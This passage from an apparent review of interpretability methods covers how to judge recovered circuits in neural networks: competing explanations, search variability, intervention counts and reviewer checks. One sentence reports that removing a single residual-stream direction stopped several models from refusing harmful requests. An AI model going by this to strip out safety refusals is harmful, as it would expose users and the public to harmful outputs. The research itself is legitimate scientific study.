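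A prediction can also be accurate for one output and miss side effects on another. In the small transformer trained on two random processes, Erramilli tried to control the model's estimate of the first process's hidden state. Using a direction that also included part of the second process reduced the average squared error from 25.02 to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 reached with the correct direction. But unwanted movement in the model's estimate of the second process rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Measuring only the first process would not have revealed this increase.

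## Judging whether a recovered circuit is the right one

A circuit that perfectly reproduces a model's behaviour may be one of thousands that would pass the same test. To judge whether it is the right one, a reviewer needs to know both how well the circuit scored and which alternatives the researcher ruled out.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

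Researchers first ran every possible subset of a network's neurons and connections as a separate network and kept the 85 circuits that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they then tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that stayed consistent from one layer to the next. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher decides which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5.

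The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for each in the network. To test a formula, they patched the activations that supposedly held one of its intermediate values and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons.

Some of the 85 circuits may not be real alternatives, since adding an unnecessary neuron to a perfect circuit can leave it perfect. The two formulas are a more serious problem, because they describe different intermediate steps and a causal test could not distinguish between them.

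As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

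Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses:

- Accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it.
- Prefer the sparsest explanation. They doubt this would be enough, because it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation over one extra neuron.
- Require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the components it leaves out do not matter.
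- Test each explanation against several different criteria.

They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

### One computation, many circuits

Language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also have many circuits for one task, but the circuits can differ less than they appear to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". The rule is the same for every word. They used four sets of words, grouped by frequency from rare to very common, and a control set that mixed them. They ran an automated search three times for each combination of five models and five word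 sets, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 39% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands. The circuits for rarer words were also larger. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

Testing the circuits on each other's words gave a different result. The researchers started with the connections that appeared for all five sets of words, then added those found for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set's words and by 73 points on the other words. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets did almost as well as complete circuits. They also swapped activations between runs on rare and common words, and in these four models the output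 followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time.

Much of the variation came from the search itself. When the researchers repeated it with new words from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three runs. The circuits still worked equally well on one another's test data. If several connections can substitute for one another, small differences in the data can determine which ones the search removes.

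Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. Ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests then showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed advantages of less than about one to three percentage points. They also did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

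The study also shows that a lenient test can make a circuit look better than it is. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections the search did not select. In the largest model, the connections common to all five sets had an accuracy 85 percentage points higher under this test than when only those connections were kept.

### Families of minimal circuits

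A sufficient set of components is minimal if none of its smaller subsets is sufficient. A task can have several minimal sets of different sizes. If a computer network has two separate routes from A to B, each route is a minimal way to deliver a packet, even if one is longer. A search that simply rewards small sets would return only the shorter route.

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, trained a search program to find all the minimal sufficient sets of components. The program proposes sets in batches and gets a reward for each sufficient set that adds something to the rest of its batch. A set with a superfluous component gets no reward if the batch also includes the same set without that component. On logic formulas with about 18 known answers each, the program found 67% of the answers, while a standard method that penalizes larger sets found 7%.

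Researchers applied a circuit-finding program to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 476 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), using multiple-choice questions on ten subjects. They patched every component outside a proposed set and counted the set as sufficient if the model's output changed less than 20% as much as when they patched everything. The program found about nine circuits per subject on average. For one subject, it found 14 circuits that used 189 components between them, but only seven components were in all 14.

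On a scale where 100% means behaving like the full model, a circuit needed at least 80% to pass the original test, but the circuits averaged only 38% on new questions from the same subjects. Some of the variety among the circuits may therefore come from the particular questions used in the search. The circuits also may not be strictly minimal, because the researchers checked that each one failed when they removed any single component but did not check every smaller subset.

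### Rival mechanisms or different descriptions?

Two circuits are rivals if they predict different results for some intervention. The researcher can then run that intervention to decide between them. If they make the same predictions for every possible intervention, they differ only in how they describe the mechanism.

By this standard, the circuits for rare and common words appear to describe one mechanism. The two XOR formulas are harder to classify because they give different intermediate steps but passed the same tests. Requiring an explanation of every neuron might rule one out. The Qwen3 circuits could be parallel routes, substitutes that matter only after an ablation, or partly a result of which questions were chosen. Their small overlap is not enough to tell which.

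Changing components separately and then together can help show whether a recovered circuit is complete. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move, in which activity on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An explanation that included only one side would have been incomplete, but the two sides were not rival mechanisms.

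### What certainty costs

Even a narrow claim about one circuit can take many interventions to establish. Suppose a researcher claims that patching a certain set of heads makes a model switch to another prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. A short experiment will probably be enough if the true rate is 99%, but if it is 90.5%, the researcher will need many more interventions to distinguish it from 90%, at which the claim would be false.

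He and colleagues measure this difficulty by the information distance from the true mechanism to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

$$D^*=\max_w\;\inf_{\theta'}\;\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials that use intervention a. The KL term is the average evidence that one trial of intervention a gives for θ over θ′. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, if the researcher divides the trials among the interventions in the best way.

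Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. Any procedure that meets this limit and is sure to confirm the claim eventually if it is true needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. If D* is zero, as it is for the two systems that behave identically at a delay of two steps, no number of trials of that kind is enough.

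For a set of heads with a true success rate of 95% and a threshold of 90%, the distance is

$$D^*=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx0.0167$$

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00, so the researcher needs at least 180 interventions on average. The number rises quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
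| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,000 |

Halving a small gap between a circuit's true success rate and the claimed rate roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to establish the claim. In tests on six GPT-2 models, measuring the success rate on 100 prompts confirmed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts still gave an error rate of 16%. Chance alone can explain errors this frequent, since a set of heads that works 89.5% of the time will succeed on more than 90 of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time.

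He et al. developed a procedure that keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough and limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. They tried it on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded the claim and how many interventions they expected to need. The procedure confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions fell within their predicted range, which they had expected to hold for 80% of claims.

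Most of these claims were that some set of at most a certain number of heads was enough to switch the answer. One successful set proves such a claim, but showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Even when the minimum size is known exactly, more than one set of that size may work. The patching changed heads only at the last token, so these sets carry the answer there but are not complete circuits for the task.

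The ten training runs of one language model all reached 91% to 99% accuracy on the name task. Patching a single head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and the other four needed at least three. A hard 90% threshold can exaggerate small differences, since a head with a 90.1% success rate counts as sufficient and one with 89.9% does not. But the differences here were often large. The best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another.

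A circuit can also change during training without a visible change in performance. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A circuit found at one checkpoint may therefore be out of date at the next.

Confirming that a component affects a model's behaviour does not necessarily reveal the component's role. In five models, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 trials to confirm that removing one direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Erramilli warns that a direction can control a behaviour without representing the concept behind it, so this result alone would not show that the direction represents harmfulness.

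### Why withheld masks matter

A component can look important because the researcher always changed it together with the real cause. Erramilli tested this in an artificial system with 64 components by giving an irrelevant component the same pattern of masks as one that affected the output.

Suppose component 4 has an effect of 2 and component 9 has none, but every mask used for fitting includes both or neither. A circuit that assigns the whole effect to component 9 would fit the data equally well. A new mask that includes component 9 without component 4 would leave the output unchanged, showing that this circuit is wrong. In Erramilli's test, independently chosen masks revealed the irrelevant component.

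Setting aside some of the original masks would not have helped, because the two components would still have appeared together. Pairs can cause the same problem, because the column for an irrelevant pair may match that of a real interaction.

Nearly identical columns also make the estimates imprecise, even if the matrix has full rank. Suppose 99 masks change both components, one changes only component 4, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. Both estimated effects then have a standard error of about 0.1, because only one mask separates them. With 50 masks of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.014 for component 4 and 0.02 for the other component.

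### Testing a circuit on the model's mistakes

The choice of prompts can also hide a circuit's failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits for the name task reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. With mean ablation, the circuits matched the model's answers on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

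The model made mistakes on fewer than 1% of the prompts in one test set, so a circuit could reproduce none of those mistakes and still agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts. The original 26-head circuit reproduced 96% of the model's average logit difference but only 15% of its mistakes. On a separate set of prompts, restoring some of the omitted heads at particular token positions raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14% to 75% and barely affected the correct answers.

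A circuit with the wrong mechanism can also reproduce the model's mistakes. The task has only two candidate names, so biasing a circuit towards the wrong one reproduces many of them. The restored heads did better than this bias, which suggests that the original circuit had left out computations the model uses.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check a claim about a circuit in the following order:

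1. **Basis:** Does the researcher say which units the circuit uses and why? Look for evidence that other units would not explain the behaviour better.
2. **Access:** What could the researcher observe and change? A claim about internal components that relies only on inputs and outputs should state its assumptions about the model's design.
3. **Prompts:** Which prompts and replacement activations did the researcher use? Check the results for different groups of prompts, including those the model gets wrong.
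4. **Rank and conditioning:** Do the masks separate the effects in the claim, including any interactions? If not, the claim can cover only their combined effect.
5. **Withheld interventions:** Does the circuit predict the results of new masks that separate components which usually changed together? Check that there are enough trials for the gap between the measured success rate and the threshold.
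6. **Rival circuits:** Did the researcher repeat the search and test each circuit on the others' prompts? If two circuits make different predictions, look for an intervention that decides between them.
7. **Scope:** Is the claim limited to what the researcher tested? The evidence may show only that three heads are enough to switch the answer on certain prompts at one checkpoint.
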